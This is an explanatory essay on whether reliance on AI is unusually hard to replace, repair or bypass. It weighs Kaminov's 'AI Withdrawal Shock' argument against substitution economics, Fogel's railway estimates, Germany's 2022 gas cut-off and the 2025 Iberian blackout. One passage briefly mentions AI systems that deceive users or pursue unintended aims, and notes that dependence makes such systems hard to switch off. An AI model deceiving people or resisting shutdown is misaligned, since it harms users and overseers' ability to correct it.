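# Does dependence on AI differ from other technological dependence because AI is hard to replace or bypass?

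## The argument and its terms

People depend on a technology when losing it would stop, or seriously worsen, something they need done. Hospitals depend on electricity in this sense, and shops depend on card payment networks. People have long lived with such dependence, mostly comfortably, because engineers know how to restore a failed system and users usually have another way to manage in the meantime. In the 2020s companies and governments began to rely in a similar way on artificial intelligence, above all on large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, which answer questions and write text and computer code. Whether this reliance differs enough from earlier kinds to need its own rules is an open question, and the answer depends largely on what people could do if the AI were gone.

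When the lift in a block of flats stops, residents may take a second lift beside it. This is *replacement*, doing the same task with another system of the same kind. A mechanic may get the first lift running again, which is *repair*. Or residents may climb the stairs, which is *bypass*, doing the task without that kind of system. Each of these counts as a *fallback* only if it is ready for use when the lift stops, so a second lift still in its crates or a locked staircase does not count. Dependence also varies between residents. A healthy tenant on the first floor hardly depends on the lift, while a wheelchair user on the ninth floor does, because she cannot bypass it by taking the stairs.

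*Withdrawal* is the loss of access to a technology that had been working. The lift may break down, the landlord may switch it off to save money, or the fire authority may order him to shut it down. The remedy depends on the cause. A mechanic can repair a burnt-out motor, but if the landlord has switched off a working lift, the residents have to change his mind, go to court or take the stairs.

### Kaminov's argument

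Sergey Kaminov (2026), in *When Intelligence Becomes Infrastructure*, argues that advanced AI may lack the fallbacks that make other dependence tolerable. He published the essay on 18 July 2026 and describes it in his notes as a conceptual framework, with no original empirical results. The core of it takes up a few sentences, which amount to this:

1. Ordinary dependence on technology is manageable, because people can replace, repair or bypass a system that fails.
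2. Advanced AI is becoming the layer through which people manage their other systems.
3. Once people lose that layer, replacement, repair and bypass are weak or missing.
4. So dependence on AI differs from other technological dependence and needs different treatment.

The numbering is a reconstruction, and Kaminov's own wording is more cautious. He writes that dependence on AI "may be different" and that AI "could become the cognitive layer through which we manage all the other layers". He uses *cognitive layer* to mean a system through which people understand, run and repair other systems. An electricity company might use AI to find a fault in the grid, send out the crews and later design the new substation. Earlier aids to thought, such as maps and calculators, each took over a narrow job, whereas generative AI can define the problem, weigh the explanations and recommend a conclusion.

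Kaminov borrows a distinction from Pascal Montagnon, who separates *augmentation*, in which AI strengthens a person's own thinking, from *substitution*, in which AI does the thinking instead. It is hard to see from outside which is happening. If one student works out an argument and asks an AI to attack it, while another asks the AI for the argument and tidies the prose, their essays may look equally good. He thinks the same can happen to a whole society, as each organisation hands over one more task for sensible reasons, until the society can no longer sustain critical technical and administrative work without AI.

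In each of his illustrations, the physical assets or records survive but the competence to use them has gone. A hospital still has its equipment but too few staff who are used to making complex decisions unaided. A software company still has its code, which AI agents wrote and maintained, but no longer employs enough engineers who understand it. A government has the data but cannot analyse them. The operators of a physically intact power network struggle to run it because they had delegated fault detection and emergency response to AI.

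Kaminov gives the name "AI Withdrawal Shock" to a rapid decline in how well institutions perform, brought on by the loss, restriction or degradation of AI on which essential systems have come to depend. He lists seven things that would decide how severe it was:

- how deeply AI is built into critical functions
- how much independent human expertise remains
- whether other models can take the place of the missing one
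- whether infrastructure can run in a reduced manual mode
- whether people can follow the documentation without AI
- whether access is spread out or concentrated
- how quickly people can rebuild the skills they have lost

The seven factors bear on premise 3, the claim that no good fallback remains. Whether other models can step in is a question of replacement, while human expertise, manual operation, readable documentation and the speed of relearning all concern bypass. Kaminov therefore treats the strength of fallbacks as something that varies from place to place, and he never establishes the premise. His recommendations also assume that replacement is possible, since he wants institutions to be able to switch from one model to another and publicly available models to be kept in reserve. Premise 3 is best read as a forecast of what will happen if nobody maintains the fallbacks. He expects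 neglect because human alternatives look more wasteful as AI becomes more reliable. The seven factors omit repair of the AI itself, which matters because an outage that engineers fix within the hour is very different from one that lasts a year.

The argument also fails if either premise 2 or premise 3 is false, because a severe shock requires both wide reach and poor fallbacks. If AI manages most other systems but a second model can take over by the afternoon, the loss affects many people only briefly. If nothing can take over but people use AI only for marginal tasks, the loss lasts but few people suffer from it.

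Even then the conclusion would not quite follow, because premise 4 is a comparison. Electricity also runs nearly everything else, and a society without it would be in deep trouble. To show that AI differs, one has to show that its fallbacks are worse than those of the older systems, or that losing it damages people's ability to recover in a way that losing electricity does not. The word "differs" is also somewhat vague. If recovery from the loss of AI were only slower, stricter versions of the existing rules for power and telecommunications might be enough. There would be a stronger reason to treat AI as a separate kind of case if losing it left people unable to repair anything at all.

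### Two claims that resemble it

Kaminov assumes an AI that is safe, useful and does what people want, and argues that the harm would come from losing it. Most writing on AI safety instead concerns systems that do harm while they are running, because someone misuses them or because they pursue aims that nobody intended. Evidence that AI models deceive their users or cause accidents therefore neither supports nor weakens his case. The two worries are still connected, because people who cannot manage without a system will find it hard to switch off when it misbehaves. Kaminov writes that losing AI would not necessarily destroy civilisation and that the scenario does not automatically imply extinction. His more immediate fear is that societies would permanently lose autonomy and the capacity to recover.

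The other claim is that AI makes people less intelligent. Kaminov cites, among other research, a 2020 study by Dahmani and Bohbot that linked habitual use of satellite navigation to poorer unaided spatial memory. He also cites a 2025 survey by Lee and colleagues, in which knowledge workers with more confidence in generative AI reported putting less effort into critical thinking. He says that none of this proves a general decline in intelligence, and that much of the evidence is short-term, self-reported or confined to narrow tasks.

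His argument does not require such a decline. A hospital that stops hiring radiologists loses the ability to read scans by hand even if every remaining doctor is as clever as before. The relevant notion is *deskilling*, the loss of the ability to do a task unaided, or the failure ever to acquire it, because a machine does the task. Deskilling makes AI harder to bypass but no harder to replace. An office whose staff have forgotten how to draft a contract can still switch to another company's AI the next morning. AI can also be hard to replace when people have kept their skills. A firm with excellent engineers may be stuck for months if it has built all its software around a single AI service and that service closes.

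### Two forerunners

Parts of the argument are more than a century old. Samuel Butler's satirical novel *Erewhon* (1872) describes a country whose people destroyed most of their machines after reading a treatise against them. Its author fears that machines will come to dominate the people who serve them, but he admits that nobody can just take the machines away. If steam power vanished suddenly, he argues, there would be "a general break-up and time of anarchy" rather than a return to earlier ways of living. The population has grown because of the machines, so losing them would be like doubling the number of people to feed with no extra food.

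This means an old method may no longer be enough to bypass a technology, even if everyone remembers it, because it served a smaller society with fewer needs. Butler also separates losing machines from losing the knowledge of how to make them. His treatise writer imagines people stripped of every tool, all machine-made food and all understanding of mechanics, and predicts that they would die out within six weeks. Without that understanding, they could not repair or replace what they had lost. A second Erewhonian author replies that machines are only extra limbs kept outside the body, and that human beings have always advanced by relying on them. He loses the debate, and the Erewhonians destroy every invention of the previous 271 years.

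*The Machine Stops* (Forster, 1909) comes closer to premise 3. Its characters live underground in single rooms, where one worldwide Machine supplies their air, food, light, music and conversation. When the music develops a fault, they complain to the committee that runs the Mending Apparatus, the part of the Machine that repairs the rest. The fault remains and they get used to it, as they do to stinking bath water and mouldy artificial fruit. Then the beds fail to appear, and the committee admits that the Mending Apparatus needs mending. This is *circular dependence*, in which repairing a system requires the system that has failed.

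The conditions for the disaster develop long before this, in peaceful years. The authorities abolish the respirators people need to breathe on the surface, and hardly anyone minds, since going outside has come to seem vulgar. Nobody understands the whole Machine. Its designers left full directions, but each of their successors has mastered only part of them. No one asks the inhabitants of Sumatra to study the workings of the central power station, which is in France, until the breakdown is well advanced. *The Machine Stops* adds this order of events, in which people lose both the means of bypass and the knowledge needed for repair before they want either. As fiction, it cannot show that real institutions behave this way, but it describes the mechanism more exactly than Kaminov does.

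### One model, one provider or all advanced AI

Unlike Forster's Machine, AI systems have competitors, so how much anyone loses when a model is withdrawn depends on what else is for sale and who holds a copy. A *frontier model* is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A *provider* is a company that runs a model and lets others use it. Most customers have *remote access*, meaning their software sends each request over the internet to the provider's computers and gets an answer back, while the model itself stays with the provider. An *open-weight model* is one whose developer has published its files, including the weights, which are the numbers the model learned in training. Anyone with suitable hardware can run an open-weight model, and nobody can withdraw the copies that already exist.

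Remote access lets a provider decide to withdraw an AI system. Kaminov says the customer has only a permission, which the provider can price, limit, monitor, modify or end. The customer can't repair the system either, since only the provider has access to the machinery. Open-weight models avoid these problems, and Kaminov calls them a possible "cognitive reserve". The *International AI Safety Report* (2025), a review chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, estimated in its November 2025 update that they lag the leading closed models by less than a year. On that estimate, an organisation that lost its frontier model but had the hardware to run an open-weight one would fall back by some months of progress rather than lose AI altogether.

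People who make this argument can confuse three losses that leave users in very different positions. The mildest is the loss of one model, as when a provider retires an old version. Customers can usually move to the provider's newer one after some testing and adjustment. Losing a provider is harder to recover from. If the company goes bankrupt, or a government forbids it to serve a country, customers lose all its models at once, perhaps along with their stored data and the tools they built around the models. They can still switch to a replacement from another company or to open-weight copies. If all advanced AI is lost, there is by definition no replacement, and people can only repair the AI or bypass it.

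The causes Kaminov lists fall across all of these. A provider that withdraws access takes away only its own models. Sanctions might cut a country off from several foreign providers at once, but open-weight copies on computers inside the country would keep working. A long shortage of energy or chips could affect those copies too, because they need machines to run on. Yet "AI Withdrawal Shock" covers every case, and because the definition includes restriction as well as loss, the term could apply to anything from a tightened usage limit to a worldwide blackout. Even his proposed test of resilience is about losing an organisation's "most capable AI systems", which leaves the weaker ones running.

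Each level of loss needs its own evidence. A company that swaps a retired model for another within a week has shown that replacement works at the mildest level, but not that it would work if every data centre were shut down. Nor can a hospital learn much from that extreme scenario about its risk when one supplier's contract ends. Premise 3 is weakest when applied to the loss of a single model. If all advanced AI is lost at once, the replacement part of the premise is true by definition, and the dispute is then about how likely such an event is, how soon engineers could restore service, and how much people could do by hand in the meantime.

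## What makes a technology hard to replace or bypass

Economists use the *elasticity of substitution* to measure how easily one input to production can replace another. Suppose AI services become 10% more expensive relative to wages, and a firm responds by moving some tasks from AI to its staff. If the ratio of staff work to AI rises by 5%, the elasticity is 0.5, which is the percentage change in the ratio divided by the percentage change in the relative price. At an elasticity of zero, the firm uses the two in fixed proportions whatever they cost, just as a carmaker fits four wheels to every car. At a very high elasticity, it treats them as interchangeable and buys whichever is cheaper. Economists call two inputs complements when the elasticity is below 1 and substitutes when it is above 1.

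AI has no single elasticity of substitution, because the value depends on the alternative. The elasticity between two competing AI models measures how easily a firm can replace one with the other, and the elasticity between AI and unaided staff measures how easily it can bypass AI. A firm may well face a high elasticity in one case and a low one in the other. Neither elasticity measures repair, which determines how long a shortage lasts.

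### A worked example

The usual formula keeps the elasticity the same however much of each input a firm uses, hence its name, the constant-elasticity-of-substitution (CES) production function. With two inputs, each measured relative to its normal level, as Baqaee and Farhi do in *The Macroeconomic Impact of Microeconomic Shocks* (2019), it reads

$$Y = \left[\, a\,A^{\frac{\sigma-1}{\sigma}} + (1-a)\,X^{\frac{\sigma-1}{\sigma}} \right]^{\frac{\sigma}{\sigma-1}}$$

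Here Y is output, A is the input at risk, X is everything else, σ (sigma) is the elasticity and a is the weight of the input at risk. In normal times, A, X and Y all equal 1. In a competitive market, the weight equals the input's share of total spending.

If A has a weight of 5% and is cut by 90% while X stays the same, then A = 0.1 and X = 1. At an elasticity of 0.5, the exponent (σ − 1)/σ is −1, so Y = 1/(0.05/0.1 + 0.95) = 1/1.45, or about 0.69, a 31% fall in output. The same steps give the other entries below. The formula is undefined at an elasticity of exactly 1, but as the elasticity nears 1 it approaches the Cobb–Douglas function, A to the power 0.05 times X to the power 0.95.

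| Elasticity of substitution | Fall in output after a 10% cut | After a 90% cut | After complete removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.6% | 79% | 100% |
| 0.5 | 0.6% | 31% | 100% |
| 1 | 0.5% | 11% | 100% |
| 2 | 0.5% | 7% | 10% |

A 10% cut reduces output by about half a per cent in every row, so the elasticity hardly matters for a small shortage, though it matters enormously for a large one. A country could therefore have its AI usage limits tightened many times without learning how it would cope with only a tenth of its usual supply.

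If the input disappears and the elasticity is above 1, output settles at (1 − a)^(σ/(σ − 1)) of its normal level. At an elasticity of 2, that is 0.95 squared, or about 90%. The loss grows quickly as the elasticity approaches 1 and reaches 43% at 1.1. At 1 or below, output drops to zero however small the input's weight, and economists call such an input *essential*. That zero may be unrealistic, because it depends on conditions that nobody has observed. At an elasticity of 1, a millionth of the normal supply would still yield half the normal output, so output collapses only when almost none of the input is left. An elasticity below 1 suggests that deep cuts could do serious damage, but it doesn't prove that society would stop.

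A very low elasticity of substitution is also easily confused with zero, but the effects can differ greatly. *The Power of Substitution* (Moll, Schularick and Zachmann, 2023), a study of Germany's loss of Russian gas, works through a 20% cut in an input with a weight of 1%. With an elasticity of zero, output falls by 20%, because a fifth of all other inputs stand idle. With an elasticity of 0.05, it falls by only 2.7%. However, the size of the cut matters. Under the same formula, with the same weight and an elasticity of 0.05, a 90% cut reduces output by 87%.

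### Why spending is a poor guide

For small changes, an input's share of spending is the right measure of its importance. This is Hulten's theorem, which the economist Charles Hulten published in 1978. In an efficient economy, if a producer whose sales equal 4% of national income becomes 1% less productive, total output falls by about 0.04%. Buyers keep buying an input until the last unit is worth only its price, so the price measures the value of having slightly more or less of it. But the price is a poor measure of the value of the units they would give up last. For example, a hospital pays the same rate for the electricity that lights its car park as for the electricity that runs its ventilators.

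Baqaee and Farhi note that Walmart and electricity production each have sales of roughly 4% of American GDP. Because their sales are about equal, Hulten's rule implies that equal shocks to the two would do equal damage, but few people would believe this of a large shock. The rule is only a first approximation, and it leaves out how much harder substitution becomes as a shortage deepens. In the worked example, it predicts a fall of 11% at every elasticity, which is correct only when the elasticity is 1.

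When a scarce input is hard to replace, buyers bid up its price so much that their total spending on it rises even though they get less of it. After the 90% cut in the example, the input's share of spending rises from 5% to 34% if the elasticity of substitution is 0.5, but falls below 2% if it is 2. Baqaee and Farhi use this effect to reassess the oil shocks of the 1970s. Crude oil rose from 1.8% of world GDP in 1972 to 7.6% in 1979, while production fell about 13% below its trend. Weighting this shortfall by the 1972 share gives a loss of 0.23% of world output, while weighting it by the average of the two shares gives 0.61%. The method works only in hindsight because it requires the share after the shock, and the small amount that firms spend on AI today is a poor guide to what they would pay if most of it disappeared.

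How widely an input is used matters too. In the same paper's model of the American economy, a large shock to oil and gas does far more damage than one to retail trade, although the two industries have similar sales. Nearly every industry uses oil, so consumers can't escape the shortage by buying different goods. If AI became the cognitive layer that Kaminov describes, it would resemble oil in this respect, and premise 2 of his argument would worsen the consequences of premise 3.

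Baqaee and Farhi also note that firms within an industry mostly sell substitutes, while different industries mostly produce complements. Losing one firm therefore tends to do less harm than its sales suggest, and losing a whole industry tends to do more. If AI follows this pattern, a rule of thumb based on spending would overstate the harm from losing one AI provider and understate the harm from losing all of them.

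### A week and a decade

Elasticities rise with time, which economists call the Le Chatelier principle. Moll and colleagues give the example of a glassworks, which probably cannot switch its melting furnace from gas to fuel oil overnight but may manage it with enough time. In the first week of a shortage, a firm has only its existing staff, machines and contracts. Within a year it can hire, retrain and buy equipment, and over a decade universities can teach different skills and engineers can redesign the product.

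Most of the evidence suggests that substitution gets easier over time. The research that Baqaee and Farhi review finds that, over the length of a business cycle, elasticities between the materials firms buy from one another are well below 1 and sometimes close to zero. In international trade, *The long and short run of trade elasticities* (2023) notes that the estimates economists treat as long-run are much higher than the short-run values they need to explain business cycles. In the worked example, if the elasticity rose from 0.2 to 2 over several years, a 90% cut would reduce output by 79% at first and by 7% in the end.

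Part of this recovery comes from workers moving into production of the missing input. Baqaee and Farhi compare two versions of an economy in which every industry needs energy, one where the energy supply is fixed and one where workers can move into producing more. At an elasticity of 0.5, this movement halves the extra damage that Hulten's rule leaves out. That result comes from their approximation, which is again more accurate for moderate shocks than for extreme ones.

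Substitution can also be easier for a whole economy than for any one firm. Moll and colleagues cite a 1955 result of Hendrik Houthakker's, in which an economy made up of firms that cannot substitute at all has an elasticity of substitution of 1. Customers can move to firms that use less of the scarce input, and importers can buy finished goods that contain it. A factory manager's claim that nothing can replace an input may therefore be true only of the factory. *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) uses the same result to caution that a figure for the whole economy reveals little about any one firm or sector. A hospital that loses its diagnostic AI, for example, may struggle to replace it even if the wider economy adapts easily.

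All of this assumes that people can do the reorganising, such as finding the new supplier, retraining the staff and redesigning the furnace. Stated more exactly, Premise 3 is that if AI does much of this work, the elasticity will start low when AI is lost and then rise very slowly or not at all.

### What Fogel asked about the railways

Robert Fogel's *Railroads and American Economic Growth* (1964) is the best-known attempt to measure how much a society needed one technology. Fogel argued that the railways' wide use was weak evidence that they had been decisive for American growth, a view earlier historians had based partly on that wide use. Leunig's review of Fogel's method, *Social savings* (2010), explains that railways only slightly cheaper than boats could have taken nearly all the traffic while adding very little to national income. Similarly, an AI tool that is only slightly better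 than the alternative may spread to every office, so wide use is weak evidence that AI is hard to replace.

Fogel's measure, the *social saving*, is the extra amount a society would have to pay to do what it now does without the new technology:

$$\text{social saving} = (\text{cost per unit without it} - \text{cost per unit with it}) \times \text{quantity now used}$$

If a million people each pay $8 for something that would otherwise cost them $10, the social saving is $2 million. Fogel estimated the social saving from American railways in 1890 by asking what it would have cost to move the same goods between the same places by water and wagon. His estimate depended almost entirely on the alternative. The railways would have saved more than a third of national income if wagons had been the only alternative, but with canals available, the saving on farm produce moving between regions was about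 1%.

Shorter journeys within a region were harder to price. Some farms were so far from water that carting their crops would have cost many times what the crops were worth, and a railway can't be worth more to a field than the field's harvest. Fogel therefore made two estimates. His "alpha" estimate assumed that farmers would have sent every shipment even without railways. His "beta" estimate assumed that Americans would have adapted by leaving some land unfarmed, improving more of their roads and digging 37 more canals, 5,000 miles in all. He worked out the canals' routes and gradients from detailed maps. With these adaptations, the saving from railways on trade within regions fell to as little as 0.8% of gross national product (GNP). Extending the alpha method to all freight, but not to passengers, he put the total saving at no more than 4.7% of GNP in 1890.

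Critics found that some of Fogel's assumptions overstated the benefit of railways and others understated it. His method assumes that people would ship just as much at the higher price, which exaggerates the benefit. Fogel later calculated that his estimate for farm products would fall by 28% if demand fell in proportion to the rise in price. He also assumed that canals could take on far more traffic without becoming congested or more expensive, which understates the benefit. Paul David argued that cheap transport had let other industries grow large and efficient, and that the true benefit might be ten times the estimate. Leunig considers that a very strong claim, for which David gave no examples, but he accepts the principle and offers the Sears mail-order business as an example. Its catalogue ran to 786 pages by 1897, and canals could hardly have supported a business of that kind.

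The finding that transfers best to other technologies is that most of the savings from railways came from replacing wagons. The busy main lines mattered less than one would expect from their traffic, because they often ran beside good waterways. Albert Fishlow, who studied the same railways, attributed only 8% of the total saving to them. By analogy, an AI that reads scans in a city full of radiologists may matter less than one in a remote clinic, even if it handles far more cases.

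### Never having a technology and losing it

Fogel's 5,000 miles of canals were hypothetical. He asked what Americans would have built if they had never had railways, but people who suddenly lose a technology have to manage with what already exists. By the 1890s, Americans had fewer usable waterways than they once had. Fogel noted in his 1962 article, *Railroads in American Economic Growth*, that they abandoned one waterway after another once the railways had won the competition for freight.

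So the 4.7% figure doesn't estimate the loss if the trains had suddenly stopped in 1890. The figure for wagons alone, over a third of national income, comes closer, but it assumes there would have been enough wagons, horses and drivers at the going price. Farmers had also settled land that was only worth farming with a railway nearby, which is Butler's point about a population that has grown up around its machines. But losing a technology can leave people better off in some ways than never having had it. Americans would have kept the towns, factories and knowledge that the railways had helped them acquire, and they could have dug the canals over the following years, moving closer to the position Fogel described.

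The same two questions can be asked about AI. If large language models had never worked, investors would have put their money into other things, including better search engines and specialised software for translation, customer service and programming, and employers would have trained more junior staff. Compared with that world, today's AI might be a moderate improvement, as the railways were over canals. But if the models all stopped tomorrow, those better search engines, specialised software and additional trained staff would not be there to replace them.

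A translation agency that would have employed forty translators had AI never existed might employ only eight with it, to check machine drafts. If it loses the AI, eight people face the work of forty. If that happens a year after the agency cut its staff, the other thirty-two are probably still in the city, still skilled and perhaps glad of the work. After twenty years, many will have retired, and universities may have closed the courses that trained their successors. The difference between losing AI and never having had it therefore depends on how far people have dismantled the alternatives. It starts small and grows as training courses close and procedures fall out of use.

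The CES function cannot show that a technology becomes harder to replace the longer people depend on it, because output in the formula depends only on how much of each input is available today. Given the same inputs, the formula produces the same output for a society that gave up its old methods decades ago as for one that gave them up last month. Representing the difference would require letting the elasticity, or the quantity of usable human skill, fall as people depend on AI for longer.

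### Essential inputs, lock-in and conveniences

People who call a technology hard to replace may mean that nothing else can do its job. A smelter that loses electricity produces no aluminium until the power returns. Electricity is therefore an essential input in the ordinary sense, however the formula behaves near zero.

They may instead mean that an adequate alternative exists but is expensive to move to, which economists call *lock-in*. A firm that has built all its software around one AI service is locked in. Moving may be difficult, but most of the cost comes once. *Measuring and Charging for Retained Context in Long-Context LLM Services* (2026) gives a rule for when to switch AI models. Switching is worthwhile only if the gain in price or quality exceeds the cost of checking, converting and moving, plus any discount the customer loses because the new provider has not stored the earlier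 conversation. If the service is withdrawn, the customer can't stay and must pay to move or go without.

A *convenience*, by contrast, is something people could quickly replace with an alternative that is only somewhat worse or more expensive. Its total value may still be very large, because a small saving for each of a hundred million users adds up. By Fogel's estimates, American railways were a large convenience along canal routes and close to an essential input where wagons were the only alternative. AI is probably also a convenience for some tasks and closer to essential for others, which is a reason to doubt any single verdict on it.

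Lock-in to AI seems to depend less and less on the model itself. According to *Token Economics for LLM Agents* (2026), it increasingly comes from the interface and from stored material such as a customer's work history, so leaving a provider can become harder even as prices fall. A shared standard for connecting models to outside tools reduces the problem, but the applications that implement it often remain partly tied to one provider.

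Usage data offer some evidence of how strongly customers are tied to particular AI models. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026) uses figures from OpenRouter, a marketplace that passes customers' requests to many providers' models. Closed models processed about 80% of the text on OpenRouter between May and September 2025, although open models achieved some 90% of their performance at a fraction of the price. The paper treats this as a sign of switching costs. That interpretation is doubtful, because changing models on OpenRouter is technically easy and customers may have wanted the extra performance. By July 2026, the closed models of the four leading American laboratories had only 23% of the traffic, but their usage was still growing in absolute terms. Much of the change may therefore reflect new work going to other models rather than existing customers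 leaving.

### What economists have measured for AI

The value individuals place on AI is the best measured of these quantities. For *What is Generative AI Worth?*, researchers at Stanford asked samples of American adults how much money they would want to give up all AI chatbots for a month. The average rose from $98 in July 2025 to $124.50 in March 2026. The median was far lower, rising from $3.40 to $11.40, so a minority of users account for most of the value. Multiplied by 115 million users and twelve months, the later average gives a benefit of about $172 billion a year. This estimate measures how much users value AI, not what they would do without it, so it does not show whether AI is a convenience or an essential input.

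There is less evidence on switching. *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026), a survey of chatbot users, asked 69 people who paid for ChatGPT how they would respond to a hypothetical 25% price rise. Fourteen (about 20%) said they would move to a competitor, which is replacement, and ten (14.5%) said they would stop using AI, which is bypass. Most of the others would keep their plan or take a cheaper one. *State of AI* (2026), a much larger study of OpenRouter traffic, found that use of a model responds only weakly to its price. This price elasticity shows how much people buy at a given price, not how well they would manage with something else. The one-off cost of switching remains unmeasured, even in the paper that defines it, because that paper's experiment measures a different quantity.

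Economists have so far mostly assumed, rather than measured, the elasticity of substitution between AI and human labour. *Cheaper AI, More Informality?* (2026) calls it the pivotal parameter of its model and acknowledges that the available estimates concern traditional machinery. *Automation and Aging in General Equilibrium* (2026) tries values from 1.5 to 10 and finds that the choice can reverse the predicted effect of AI on wages. Forecasts of job losses seldom mention that if AI can easily replace workers, as such high values imply, then by the same formula workers can easily replace AI. With an elasticity of 1.5 and a weight of 5% on AI, losing AI entirely would reduce output by about 14%. Workers can replace AI this easily only while they are still available and still know how to do the job.

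Kaminov worries about the loss of all advanced AI within days. Nobody has a reliable figure for that case, and we can't get one from the Stanford survey because each respondent imagines giving up AI alone, while employers, banks and hospitals in their country keep theirs. Someone in that position could still ask a colleague to run a query.

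## Whether ordinary infrastructure can be replaced, repaired or bypassed

Whole countries have lost gas, electricity or computers at once. These losses test the first premise of Kaminov's argument, that dependence on ordinary technology is manageable because people can replace, repair or bypass a system that fails.

### Germany without Russian gas

Before Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, Germany bought about 55% of its gas from Russia. The gas came by pipeline, and Germany had no terminal where tankers could unload liquefied natural gas (LNG). Within two weeks of the invasion, *What if?* (Bachmann, Baqaee and colleagues, 2022) estimated that a complete stop to Russian energy imports would lower German GDP by 0.5% to 3% in the short run, compared with a fall of 4.5% in the pandemic year of 2020.

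Other forecasts were much gloomier. The Bundesbank, Germany's central bank, predicted a loss of 5.1%, while studies paid for by trade unions and business associations predicted losses of 6% to 12%. The head of the chemicals company BASF warned of the country's worst crisis since the Second World War. The pessimists mostly expected the shortage to spread along supply chains, with less gas meaning less glass, then fewer bottles, then less medicine. Bachmann and colleagues expected firms to find alternatives at each step, even if inputs were very hard to substitute.

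Russia reduced the flow of gas through its main pipeline to Germany to 40% in June 2022, then to about 20%, and stopped it completely on 31 August. German GDP still grew by nearly 2% over the year, then shrank by 0.4% and 0.1% in the two winter quarters. Output in energy-intensive industries such as chemicals and glass fell by almost 20%, but the rest of industry hardly suffered, and Moll and colleagues found no sign that losses had cascaded from one industry to another, as had been feared.

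Their retrospective also shows where the replacement gas came from. Between July 2022 and March 2023, Germany lost supplies equal to 41% of its earlier consumption, counting indirect deliveries and re-exports. Extra imports from other countries equalled 34%. Norway provided almost half of these, and much of the rest was LNG from countries such as the United States and Qatar, mostly arriving through Dutch, Belgian and French terminals. Germany hurried to build its own terminals, but the first opened only in mid-December 2022 and they contributed about 3%.

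Germany therefore coped mostly by replacing the lost gas. It also used about 20% less gas than before, partly by finding substitutes and partly by going without. BASF made less ammonia, which takes a lot of gas to produce, at its main German site and imported it from its plants abroad. Households cut their gas use by 17%, largely, it seems, by heating fewer rooms or keeping them cooler. This was neither replacement nor bypass, because they got less heat.

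Two of the three people who wrote the retrospective had also worked on the original forecast, so they were assessing their own work. They acknowledge that growth of 2% does not show the forecast was right, because the forecast estimated the loss relative to a year in which the gas kept flowing. The growth figure does make the worst forecasts very hard to believe, since a 12% loss would mean the German economy had been on course to grow by around 12%. But the data don't distinguish a loss of 1% from one of 3%, and they don't entirely rule out the Bundesbank's figure. Moll and colleagues also say that their model left out an important effect, the fall in other consumer spending when energy bills rise.

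Mild weather helped Germany less than many people supposed. Moll and colleagues calculate that it accounted for under 13% of the gas the country saved in 2022. Germany also had bad luck, because repairs to French nuclear reactors and a drought that weakened hydroelectric plants kept demand for gas-fired power high in Europe. Moll and colleagues also estimate that Germany could have managed a cut-off five months earlier and still ended the winter with its gas stores about a quarter full.

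Policy mattered more. In *Discussion of The Power of Substitution* (2023), the economist Tarek Hassan argues that forecasts of this kind assume governments leave price signals intact, which many do not. Germany kept them intact by paying households a sum based on their past consumption while leaving the price of each extra unit at the market level, so a family that turned down the heating kept the full saving.

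The German case is evidence about replacement only in a moderate shortage. Other suppliers made up most of the loss, so Germany still had four-fifths of its usual gas, and a cut that small does limited damage even when the input is hard to replace. Germany could also outbid other buyers. Tankers went to Europe because Europeans paid extremely high prices, and Asian LNG imports fell from 1,640 to 1,330 terawatt-hours in 2022, although weak Asian demand may explain part of the fall. Similarly, a country that lost access to one AI provider could turn to the others only if they had spare computing capacity.

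### Restarting a dead grid

Electricity customers rarely have even this option, because only one grid reaches most homes. At 12:33 on 28 April 2025, the power systems of mainland Spain and Portugal collapsed. About 55 million people lost power, according to Bialek (2026). Excessive voltage triggered safety devices that disconnected generators to protect them, but the voltage then rose further and more generators dropped out. The collapse took 27 seconds from the first disconnection. Both countries had systems that automatically cut off some customers to keep the power on for the rest, but these could not stop a collapse caused by overvoltage (Gouverneur, 2025, *Blackout in Spain and Portugal on 28 April 2025*).

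Most power stations need electricity to start. It runs their pumps, fans and control systems, and it usually comes from the grid. When the whole grid is dead, restarting it therefore involves a circular dependence. Engineers break the circle with a procedure called *black start*, which goes roughly as follows:

1. Operators open switches across the network, so that the first generator to start doesn't have to supply a whole region.
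2. Staff start a power station that needs no outside supply. Hydroelectric plants are well suited to this, since a battery or small diesel engine can power the controls and open the gates that let the water through.
3. Operators connect the plant to a nearby line and a few customers, which creates a small working grid called an *island*.
4. They add customers in small blocks. Generation has to match consumption at every moment, and too large a block could make the generator slow down and disconnect, leaving the island dead again.
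5. They send power from the island to larger stations, which can then start too.
6. They join the islands together, after bringing their alternating currents into step.

A neighbouring grid that still works can speed up the restart, since its power can start the stations directly. Spain used both methods. On the day, its grid operator, Red Eléctrica, described the aim as giving generators voltage so that they could start and pass it on (Strategic Energy, 2025). Portugal, which borders only Spain, began with two plants of its own. According to the research institute INESC TEC, the operators there first connected blocks of demand of about 5 megawatts, then 10, then 30. The first blocks were tiny compared with Portugal's past peak demand of about 9,000 megawatts, a figure from the American research institute EPRI (2025).

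ENTSO-E (2025), the association of European grid operators, published a preliminary timetable of the restoration. The last entry below is from Red Eléctrica (2025).

| Local time | Step |
|---|---|
| 12:33 | The Spanish and Portuguese grids collapse |
| 12:44 | The first line from France into Spain is live again |
| 13:04 | The link between Morocco and Spain follows |
| By about 13:30 | Several Spanish hydroelectric plants begin their black start |
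| 16:11 and 17:26 | Portugal's two black-start plants succeed after earlier failures |
| 18:36 | The first line between Spain and Portugal is live again |
| 00:22 | Operators finish restoring the Portuguese transmission grid |
| About 04:00 | Operators finish restoring the Spanish transmission grid |
| 07:00 | 99.95% of Spanish demand is back |

Most customers waited a long time for power after the first line came back. Spain had eight power islands running by 3:30 pm, according to the trade publication Power Peak Digest, but S&P Global reported that after 7 pm Red Eléctrica had still restored only a fifth of mainland demand. Some areas were without power for up to 16 hours. heise online's *Blackout on the Iberian Peninsula*, a summary of the official investigation, reports that some black-start units failed to start and that several local distribution companies and major grid users had trouble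 communicating.

Meanwhile trains and metros stopped, traffic lights went dark, shops could not take cards, and many people lost their phone signal. A few places, including hospitals and Spain's nuclear sites, could bypass the grid because they already had generators. According to Enlit, an energy news service, Portugal's operator gave priority to restoring hospitals, water supply and transport. The encyclopedia article *2025 Iberian Peninsula blackout* reports at least seven deaths in Spain. Three were members of one family, apparently poisoned by carbon monoxide from a faulty petrol generator at home.

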